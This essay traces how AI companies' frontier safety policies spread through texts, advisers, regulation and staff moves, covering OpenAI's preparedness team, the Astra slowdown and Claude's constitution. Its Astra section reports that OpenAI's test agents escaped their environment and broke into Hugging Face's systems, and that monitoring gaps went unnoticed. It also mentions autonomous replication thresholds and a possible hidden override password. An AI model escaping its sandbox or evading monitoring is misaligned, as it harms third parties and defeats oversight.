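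ARC Evals' concern with what its post called "autonomous replication and adaptation" is more distinctive and easier to trace. OpenAI's 2023 framework included the ability to "survive and replicate in the wild" among its signs of critical risk. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, used ARC Evals' exact term when it listed the danger. But in April 2025 OpenAI moved the ability to a list of subjects for further research, six months after Anthropic weakened its own threshold for it. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The part of the proposal that most clearly came from ARC Evals has therefore lasted less well than the general structure, which could have come from almost anywhere.

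### Where the wording is close

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a sample policy for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. Several of its phrases closely match wording in Microsoft's framework.

| Subject | METR's sample policy | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a model for tests | "a multi-agent setup"; "whatever tools and plugins will maximize its odds of success" | "a multi-agent setup"; "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance" |
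| Reporting what it can't do | "what tasks the model robustly cannot complete" | "tasks that the model robustly fails to complete" |
| Testing honestly | "a good-faith attempt to determine what capabilities our models could have" | "a good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model" |
| Announcing changes | "public at the same time that we adopt them" | "public at the same time as we adopt them" |
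| Keeping thieves out | "most cybercrime organizations or insider threats" | "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" |

These five matches are hard to explain without some connection, though any one of them could be a coincidence. The phrase about tools and plugins is especially strong evidence, because there are many other ways to say that testers should give a model every advantage. Microsoft kept the phrase when it revised its policy a year later.

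Microsoft may not have taken its wording directly from this sample. METR's sample is undated but cites a paper from December 2024, so METR finished this version either shortly before Microsoft published its policy in February 2025 or afterwards. Some of the language may be older, since METR had offered sample wording for each of the five components in September 2023. METR and Microsoft may also have drawn on a third text. The security phrase probably comes from RAND's report, which both cite. Microsoft's wording about extending the resources used in testing to match those of likely attackers is also close to a sentence in Anthropic's policy.

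The shared phrases do not show that Microsoft's drafters worked alone from a document. The policy would contain the same wording whether an adviser from METR pasted a paragraph into a draft or a lawyer copied it from the web. Only drafts or correspondence could settle this, and Microsoft has published neither.

G42's text is a useful comparison because METR's help with it is on record. G42 promises to use "agentic tool usage" and other techniques to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", and both phrases are in METR's sample. If a G42 model does worse on public tests than another company's model that is definitely below a threshold, G42 will also presume that its model is below that threshold. METR's sample has a similar rule. So G42, which had METR's help, and Microsoft, which had no known help, share language with METR to a broadly similar degree. Similar wording is good evidence of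 contact with METR's ideas, but in these two policies it doesn't show whether the ideas came through the personal channel or the text channel.

### What companies took from each other

Resemblances among the remaining policies suggest borrowing from other companies at least as often as from METR. Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon later wrote of "Critical Capability Thresholds". Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Anthropic's first policy had the same three-month interval, with a fourfold increase in effective computing power as the trigger. Naver's drafters had very likely seen Anthropic's rule, although they chose a looser number and left out the capability thresholds that gave the tests their purpose.

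Meta seems to have contributed more of its own ideas. Its policy starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons, and works back to the scenarios in which a model would "uniquely enable" them. OpenAI, which had adopted a policy before Meta, later took some of its criteria from Meta's, so ideas did not only spread from METR to Anthropic and then to the other companies.

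Cohere and NVIDIA adopted the format of METR's proposal but less of its content. The policy from Cohere, which sells models to businesses, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code. The policy from NVIDIA, the chipmaker, includes discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. METR's proposal was about catastrophes that could follow from new AI abilities, and neither company has capability thresholds. A company might well write a policy like this if it found the format useful but the concern about catastrophes unconvincing.

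xAI did set thresholds, using the tests that its adviser Dan Hendrycks had helped to develop. Yet it described them as thresholds that it "may utilize". A company can therefore get quite specific measures from an outside expert and still commit itself to very little.

### Texts written to be copied

METR's sample policy for less advanced developers is easy to copy, with blanks for benchmark limits and for the names of the committee and auditor. The developer starts with tests that need few resources. Once a model reaches one of the limits, the developer must evaluate it thoroughly, match security to the danger, and halt development if it can't confirm adequate security within four weeks. A small company could fill in the blanks in an afternoon, but doing what the policy requires would take far longer.

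The public-domain sample, which METR last updated in August 2025, is for frontier developers. METR offered an earlier version in English, French and Chinese. Some of the sample's thresholds are very specific. For example, a model would need stricter safeguards if it could solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. Such wording could help show which policies borrowed from the sample, because several companies would be unlikely to choose the eight-hour figure independently. OpenAI's tiers for cyberattacks, published nine months later, don't use it.

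METR says its samples are illustrative and not recommendations. It based the public-domain sample mainly on the European Union's code of practice and partly on its own summary of what companies had already published, so the sample doesn't purely reflect METR's views. METR's ideas influenced Anthropic's policy, other companies adapted parts of that policy, and METR then summarised the results and used them in a sample for more companies. A resemblance between the sample and a later policy could therefore have originated at any of these steps.

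The Seoul commitments of May 2024 have probably had more effect than METR on which companies publish policies. Companies that signed promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't stay below them, and to provide accountability and some openness to the public. These promises cover all five of METR's components, so a company that had never heard of METR could have got the whole structure from a text that governments had asked it to sign.

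The commitments also came with a deadline, the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Microsoft and G42 both published their frameworks that month. The shared deadline is the obvious reason for the timing, although policies that spread as texts should also appear at about the same time. It would be a mistake to count the two frameworks as separate cases of METR's argument persuading a company.

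Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments, but by December 2025 METR counted only twelve with published policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and several others separately from the companies with frameworks. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a policy on severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The companies without policies had made the same commitments as the rest, and had the same public examples and offer of help from METR. Perhaps no one inside them cared enough to write a policy, or perhaps they didn't think their models were dangerous.

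### When the text became a legal duty

The early policies were promises that companies could rewrite at will and break with only some embarrassment. In Europe, a developer can now show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets detailed criteria. The framework must define measurable risk levels based on what models can do, including at least one level that the signatory's model has not yet reached. Signatories must also update the risk reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

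California's SB 53 leaves more of the content to the developer, but the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The sum is also tiny for the largest developers. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A ruling that a company broke the law could hurt it more than the fine.

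A law like this encourages vague promises, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise one. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer "may consider" to "will". Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve published policies already used such language for major decisions like pausing development. Someone who proposes a firm threshold to a company now has to persuade its lawyers as well as its safety staff, which is probably easier to do as an employee than through a paper.

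The policies also clearly draw on the legal texts. The code names four main dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework covers exactly these four. Microsoft's 2025 policy had no separate categories for loss of control or harmful manipulation, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has both. The two companies describe loss of control in almost the same terms, as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The same phrase appears in METR's public-domain sample, which METR says drew primarily on the code. Anyone who compared only METR's sample and the companies' policies might credit METR with wording that all three took from the EU.

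Microsoft's revision also relaxed a commitment on testing. In 2025 the company promised to repeat its deeper tests at least every six months, but in 2026 it promised to repeat them only after a material change in the risk from a model. A company can relax parts of its policy even when the law requires the policy to cover more subjects.

METR had hoped for rules of this kind from the start. In a 2023 post, it predicted that regulators would benefit from existing practices to build on "and people to hire", so it expected its proposal to spread through both texts and people. SB 53 and the EU rules now require companies to deal with some of METR's ideas, whether or not they have ever employed or met anyone who worked on them.

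### Whether companies with outside help wrote better policies

A policy can mention every important subject and still promise little. Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, measured the substance of twelve policies by scoring them on 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following an approach that SaferAI's Siméon Campos and others had proposed. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Scores were low, with a median of 18%.

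Two more columns in the table show each company's known links to people who wrote safety proposals and how many of nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, METR found in the company's policy.

| Company | Known help, hires or board members | METR's elements (of 9) | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR helped with drafting; Christiano was a trustee | 9 | 34% |
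| OpenAI | Karnofsky was on the board until 2021; Leung joined the staff | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | METR and SaferAI helped with drafting | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | None known | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Shevlane and Dafoe on the staff | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | None known | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | None known | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | Hendrycks as adviser | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | None known | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | None known | 7 | 11% |
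| Naver | None known | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | None known | 4 | 8% |

The five companies with a known link average 25%, and the other seven average 15%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, because only ten of the 792 possible groups of five companies score at least as well as the linked five.

But the links aren't random. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three adopters, so they have had the most time to revise their policies. They also build some of the most capable models and have large safety teams. Much the same traits attract people who write safety proposals. Without these three, the only linked companies are G42 and xAI, which average 20% against 15% for the other seven. Five of the 36 possible pairs among these nine companies would have an average at least as high, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

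The gap could also nearly disappear with one new fact. "None known" is weak evidence that a company had no help from METR, since METR supports companies privately and they don't have to disclose it. Magic might have had some help, because it uses ARC Evals' term for autonomous replication. If it did, the linked companies among the later adopters would average 17%, only two points above the others.

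SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which SaferAI staff then graded using criteria that grew out of SaferAI's own work. The graders may have been fair, and they published their reasons for each of the 780 scores. Even so, a company that takes SaferAI's advice is likely to do well on SaferAI's test. G42's 24% shows that outside advisers can get their preferred content into a policy, but it is much weaker evidence that the policy is better by anyone else's standard.

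Anthropic's score is out of date because SaferAI graded its policy before version 3.0. The newer version might lose marks for dropping the general promise to pause and gain some for outside review and regular Risk Reports. All the scores measure what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues warn that they judged whether commitments were present, not their quality, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents.

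Meta and Microsoft are probably the most informative cases. Neither has a known link to anyone who wrote these proposals, yet METR found all nine elements in both policies, and the two companies score about as well as Google DeepMind, which employed two of the proposals' writers. This counts against the view that a company without a personal connection will adopt nothing or only the easy parts. Both companies are rich, had promised in Seoul to publish a safety policy and could study several earlier ones, so a smaller company might not manage the same from reading alone. Naver and Cohere, which scored 10% and 8%, are consistent with this, though they also had less reason to worry about catastrophic risks from their models.

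AI companies could still copy a lot of good text from each other's policies. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion from the other eleven. That is three times the median and 20 percentage points more than Anthropic's score. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75% and the median company gets 20%. Much of this improvement would need no new science. For instance, Anthropic's policy describes in detail the role of an executive responsible for it, while most of the other companies' policies include no such role. Anthropic's description is free to read, so lack of access doesn't explain why the others haven't adopted it.

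## What happened to policies when safety staff left

Staff departures offer a rough test of whether a safety policy depends on its text or on the people who support it. If the text is enough, the policy should continue to bind successors who had no part in writing it. Otherwise, it should weaken once its supporters leave.

OpenAI is the main case because it has reorganised its safety work so often. It published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Between then and August 2026, three people led the team responsible for the framework and then moved to other jobs. Over the same period, the company rewrote the framework once and had to apply its strictest rule for the first time.

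### Three heads of preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former senior employee recalls that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all".

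Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, then stepped down the following spring to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI divided the preparedness work among several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends safeguards, in charge of governing all of it.

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). The following February it hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic. He held the post for about five months. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for biological and cyber risks.

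According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for each type of risk reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement and differ mostly on whether it still counts as a team.

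OpenAI also closed or merged other safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists several of them. The table shows these changes alongside the framework's history.

| Date | People and teams | The framework |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | | OpenAI publishes the trial version |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave; OpenAI closes their Superalignment team, which worked on controlling smarter-than-human AI | |
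| July 2024 | Candela replaces Mądry | |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigns; OpenAI closes his AGI Readiness team | |
| April 2025 | Candela announces that he has stepped down | OpenAI publishes version 2 |
| February 2026 | Scandinaro arrives; OpenAI closes its Mission Alignment team | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as "High" risk for cyberattacks |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, leaves; safety staff now report to a research executive | |
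| August 2026 | The Financial Times reports the end of the Preparedness team | OpenAI slows work on a model that may be "Critical", and promises to revise the framework |
| October 2026 | David Robinson explains his resignation | |

All three heads of preparedness stayed at OpenAI when they gave up the job. Colleagues could still ask them for advice, and a spokesperson expected Candela to remain involved "in some capacity". OpenAI therefore probably kept more of their tacit knowledge than a list of personnel changes suggests. But three times in about two years, a senior person whose main job was to object gave up that job.

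### Whether the weakening came first

Brundage's resignation after more than six years at OpenAI is the clearest example of why departures are hard to interpret. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Brundage's job had shrunk from safety testing and national and international governance to only preparing for a future superhuman AI. Brundage also complained that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish. OpenAI had thus reduced his influence before he resigned, and his exit looks more like a result of that reduction than a cause of it.

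OpenAI was also already rushing safety testing by the time Sutskever and Leike left, so the loss of safety staff doesn't explain how the rush began. Meyer reports that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Sutskever and Leike left that same month, and Mądry kept his post until July. The following April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. OpenAI disputed that report and called its safety practices rigorous.

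When Leike left OpenAI, he said publicly that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If people leave because a policy is already weakening, comparing the policy before and after their departure will make the departure look like the cause of a decline that helped lead them to leave. About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, so this reverse causation could account for much of the apparent effect of losing them.

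Departures for unrelated reasons are a better test of whether a policy depended on the person who left. Six months after Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust for a government job, the company weakened the autonomous replication threshold he had helped to devise. That timing is what we would expect if the threshold depended on his presence. But OpenAI later gave the same danger lower priority, four years after Christiano had left its staff, so the two companies may have come to the same view of the threat.

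### What the second version kept and dropped

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025, the day after Candela announced his change of job. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been "really closely involved in preparing the successor". So OpenAI began loosening the policy before its head of preparedness left the post, and he helped to write the new version, as Holden Karnofsky later did at Anthropic.

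| Subject | Version 1, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models at the highest risk level | No further development while the risk is still critical after safeguards | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical |
| Persuasion | A tracked danger with its own thresholds | No longer tracked |
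| Autonomous replication | A sign of critical risk | A subject for research |
| Models specially trained to do well at dangerous tasks | A promise to test them | No such promise |
| Less careful competitors | No such clause | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Misaligned models used inside the company | One sentence on alignment | A prominent part of the framework |

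The new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old critical threshold had described a model persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action". He put the argument to o3, one of OpenAI's own models, and got back a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

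Not every change weakened a policy. The online comparison *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new version's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. It also judged that the framework was not much of a commitment, because the parts on safeguards didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out the missing promise about specially trained models. He was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Former employees can still hold a company to its written policy, and may do so more freely than current staff. But to notice that a promise has been removed, they have to know what the policy used to contain. Current staff are also unlikely to follow promises they don't know about. Another former employee told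 Obsolete that even on the inside, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

The clause about competitors is what one would expect if commercial pressure, rather than the loss of staff, drove the rewrite. Anthropic had widened its exception for rivals six months earlier without comparable departures. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* also connects the change to competition. If more safety staff had stayed at OpenAI, they might have resisted the clause, but Anthropic's example suggests they could easily have lost.

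### The Astra slowdown

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

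The next day OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios confirmed in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

This is the best evidence in OpenAI's record that a written policy can outlast the people responsible for it. Mądry and Candela had moved on long before, Heidecke had just left, and by most accounts Scandinaro had a new job, but the company still used the definition it had published in April 2025 and accepted a costly delay. It had already used the framework's lower level, High. In June 2025 it added safeguards as its models approached that threshold for biology, and in February 2026 it treated a model as High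 for cyberattacks.

Axios contrasted OpenAI's decision with Anthropic's removal, six months earlier, of its general promise to pause. OpenAI had kept a rule for stopping and applied it, despite losing so many safety leaders. Anthropic gave up most of its own rule while a co-originator of that policy was on its staff. A simple version of the personal channel would imply the opposite pattern.

The text was probably not the only reason for the decision. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company later said it paused after the Hugging Face incident to secure its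 research systems. The pause would probably have happened without any framework. California's SB 53 also gave OpenAI a legal reason to follow its own rules.

The rule was also easier to satisfy than it sounds. It required OpenAI to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company listed stricter controls within a day. Work that met those controls could continue, but OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its own safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that ordinary users would not get the model's strongest cyber abilities at launch.

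Some people at OpenAI still wanted the framework to work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, quotes the safety researcher Boaz Barak as "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Experts had to break into hardened software with Astra's help before OpenAI could settle on the rating. Because the threshold refers to "many" systems and "hardened" targets, a less careful group could look at the same results and decide that the model falls just short.

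During the same weeks, a problem emerged that the framework had not prevented. OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test and training run in which a model could use tools. It extended the monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs it watches, and concluded that it needed to go beyond the current framework. An experienced evaluator might have noticed the gap earlier, although the gap existed while OpenAI employed many experienced evaluators.

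Moving safety staff into research teams could make such gaps more or less likely. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told employees that integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. Critics made the usual objection that a team reporting to research has less power to delay a product. The Astra decision came only weeks after the change, which is too soon to show who is right.

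### The author of the safety reports

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. These reports describe what a company's tests found, and outsiders relied heavily on them to check whether OpenAI was following its framework. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he announced that he had resigned and argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks the problem is the culture rather than a missing rule.

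Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports the employee's main argument. He says OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response, and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow with the models' abilities. He wants standards closer to those of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

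If Robinson is right, OpenAI's written policy survived the loss of its supporters but affected daily work less than it appears to. Meyer and Rowan described this kind of gap between formal structure and conduct. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also delayed another release, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Robinson's essay cannot have caused that delay, because commentators were already discussing the delay in late September. The delay is compatible with Robinson's account, since a threshold can stop a dangerous model while leaving staff to rush everything below it.

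Robinson says in the essay that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. He must have joined only months before the company published its first framework, so most of the people applying it in 2026 had arrived later. With turnover this fast, staff at a company without a written policy would have trouble keeping track of what it had agreed to do.

Six weeks after the essay, OpenAI brought in outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside organisations to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within. They work in a secure space on site and can talk to employees, under rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing what they find. METR's staff therefore gained direct contact with OpenAI employees without taking jobs there, three years after the company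 had linked to their proposal. The assessors might replace some of the expertise that OpenAI lost, but they depend on the company for access and have less authority than an executive who can delay a launch.

### Moves between rivals

Safety staff who leave one developer often go to another. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Each of them could in principle have brought parts of their old employer's policy to their new one.

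Scandinaro is the most promising case because OpenAI hired him to run the relevant team. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to make changes across the company with him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. But ten months before he arrived, OpenAI had already added the features of its framework that most resemble Anthropic's, which are the reports on capabilities and safeguards and the clause about competitors. It had also disclosed the High cyber rating before he joined.

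OpenAI does not appear to have revised the framework while Scandinaro was in charge. Its governance framework of May 2026 was a document for regulators. He may have influenced the stricter monitoring of August, or how seriously colleagues took the Astra results, but nothing OpenAI has published credits him with either. Five months is also a short time to change a policy. Karnofsky needed a year at Anthropic, and he had much better connections.

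The effect of the moves to Anthropic is also hard to trace. Leike and Schulman joined some months before Anthropic issued the second version of its RSP in October 2024, but the changelog does not name drafters. Leike was known more for alignment research than for company policy, and Schulman left after about six months. For these three people, published text explains the similarities better than staff moves do, since OpenAI itself cited Anthropic's published policy.

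An earlier departure probably mattered far more. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they thought it was putting commercial success before safety. They founded Anthropic, which had a safety policy three months before OpenAI did. They may have influenced OpenAI's policy more as competitors than they would have as employees, though nobody can know what they would have achieved by staying. Counting departures as losses can therefore be misleading, because a safety researcher who moves to another developer may strengthen its policy as much as the move weakens the former employer's.

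### Leaving the industry, or staying

Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and left the industry. When he quit, he accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in a race to build models that improve themselves, BNN Bloomberg reported in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He told TIME that many colleagues felt resigned to the race and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought everything might get out of control.

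Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, quoted Coxon's description in his open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect government regulation to arrive in time, and he rejected each company's belief that it had to win because only it would use the technology morally. He was also openly recruiting, inviting staff to join groups such as LawZero, his nonprofit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

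Bengio granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. Brundage had made a stronger case for working at OpenAI in the post announcing his departure. He thought people should still join if they took seriously that their actions and statements would shape the company's culture, perhaps for a long time. He left because he could publish more freely outside and because people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype.

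The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if careful people stopped doing the work. Bengio thinks their work helps the companies ship models and makes them look safer than they are, so a company without it might have to slow down. Defenders of staying expect the company to continue with less careful replacements. OpenAI's record gives the defenders some support, because although its written rule survived several changes of leadership, someone still had to run the tests on Astra, decide the results were alarming and report them to executives who had a product to launch. It also gives Bengio some support, because OpenAI's safety staff did not prevent the rushed tests or the break-in at Hugging Face.

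Coxon's resignation cannot settle whether staff departures change company policies. Anthropic had not changed its policy's text by early December. It slowed its development in November, but no public evidence connects the slowdown to the resignation. One researcher's exit is also a poor guide to the effects of the mass departure that Bengio wants. A company can usually replace one evaluator, but it would struggle to replace most of the people who know how to test for a threshold, and the law might still require it to do the testing.

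## What authors, staff and observers say about joining and writing

Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice to the one Bengio recommends. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, where he had written about AI risk for nearly seven years, and joined Anthropic to work on Claude's constitution, a long description of the values and behaviour that Anthropic trains its Claude models to have. A frontier safety policy covers the company's own conduct instead, but outsiders' ideas can get into either document when they join the company or when its staff read their work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explained the move at length and went through the arguments against it.

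### Why a writer took the job

Carlsmith joined and later led a team at Open Philanthropy that relied heavily on writing. Its members published long reports on how soon powerful AI might arrive, how much it would change the economy and how it could go wrong. They wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow the argument and either accept it or find the mistake, even if those readers didn't trust Open Philanthropy. They knew that most potential readers would never engage that closely, but they wrote the reports anyway, partly to keep their own thinking healthy.

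Carlsmith thought his background suited the work on the constitution, which he expected to matter more as AI systems gained influence. He also wanted direct contact with the forces shaping AI development, which he had been writing about "from a greater distance for many years". He was finishing a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, and hoped that working with the people most likely to put such plans into practice would show him what the essays were missing. He expected to learn a lot even if he later left.

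The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety* questioned 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024 instead of relying on their papers, because many of the field's opinions "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations" at AI companies and shared offices. That supports Carlsmith's hope of learning from the inside, but according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some company employees have little more access to the models than academics do.

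Carlsmith took the objections to joining Anthropic seriously. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic might play an important part in that. He worried that taking the job would signal more approval than he felt, and wrote the post partly to prevent that impression. He also worried that his colleagues' opinions would distort his own. He had already published his main views, so a change would be easier to notice, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company. But he refused to promise that his views would never move towards Anthropic's, since he might learn something there.

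He also worried that a salary and shares could make him reluctant to press for anything that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. He had a weaker answer to the concern about concentrating talent at one company. Anthropic already employs so many people who care about safety that each new one adds to the risk of groupthink and may leave fewer people willing to criticise the company. He accepted this drawback because he thought Anthropic was a notably better place than others for this work.

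One reader replied that Carlsmith's post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and thought he would do more good by working towards an international treaty. Another saw only an honest disagreement about how strong the objections were. Carlsmith's openness about the objections makes his account more credible than a press release. But he showed it to the communications staff of both employers before publication, and he wrote it just after deciding, when most people want to believe they chose well.

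### How much of the constitution is his

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) published *Claude's Constitution* on 21 January, about ten weeks after Carlsmith started at Anthropic. The title page marks him and Amanda Askell as lead authors. According to the acknowledgements on Anthropic's website, Askell wrote most of the document, while Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty, safety, concentrations of power and Claude's wellbeing, and took the lead in revising the draft from the autumn of 2025. These credits are much better evidence of what one person contributed than Anthropic's changelog for the RSP, which names no drafters.

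Anthropic had a version of its constitution before Carlsmith arrived. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that late in 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the text in training. Anthropic released that model the month Carlsmith started, so it must have done most of the training earlier. The company would have had a constitution without him, though probably a somewhat different one.

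Some of the published text resembles what he had written outside the company. In his November post he argued that in "a wiser, more prudent, and more coordinated world" nobody would allow a company to pursue superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, with today's knowledge. The section on Claude's wellbeing, which he partly wrote, states that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. The wording is close, but the section's claim is much milder, because Anthropic could stay in business under more caution but not under a ban. The company may have softened his view, or the line may come from the draft he inherited. If he inherited it, the resemblance shows only that Anthropic hired someone who already agreed with part of the draft.

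The passages on power have a clearer connection with his old team. His colleagues Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden had studied how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, and the constitution directs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Both had moved to other nonprofits by the time Anthropic thanked them, among 17 outside commenters, for detailed feedback or discussion. If they influenced the document, they did so by commenting on a draft rather than by joining the company.

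Carlsmith also had ties to the company before he joined. Karnofsky, his former colleague at Open Philanthropy, gave feedback throughout the drafting of his essays. The essays may have helped Carlsmith get the job, which would be a case of mediation, but a former colleague's good opinion could have helped as much.

### Publishing from inside a company

An author who joins a company may gain influence over its documents but lose some influence over people outside it. Carlsmith negotiated terms for his public writing before he accepted a job at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval for public writing specifically about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he informally updates the communications staff about what he plans to publish on AI. He still expected some friction from social pressure, confidential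 information and lack of time, and said he would treat serious interference with his writing as a strong reason to leave.

Four months into his job at Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith (2026) gave a public talk on AI constitutions at Yale Law School. He said he was proud of Claude's constitution in many ways, but that he and his colleagues were "flying by the seat of our pants" and that the present way of choosing an AI system's values was "not remotely acceptable". He described the decision process as "pretty informal", with the usual hierarchy of a private company. He added that publishing the constitution doesn't let outsiders check the training data or rule out a hidden password that would make Claude ignore its rules. When a listener asked how Anthropic uses the document to generate training data, he answered briefly and declined to say much more.

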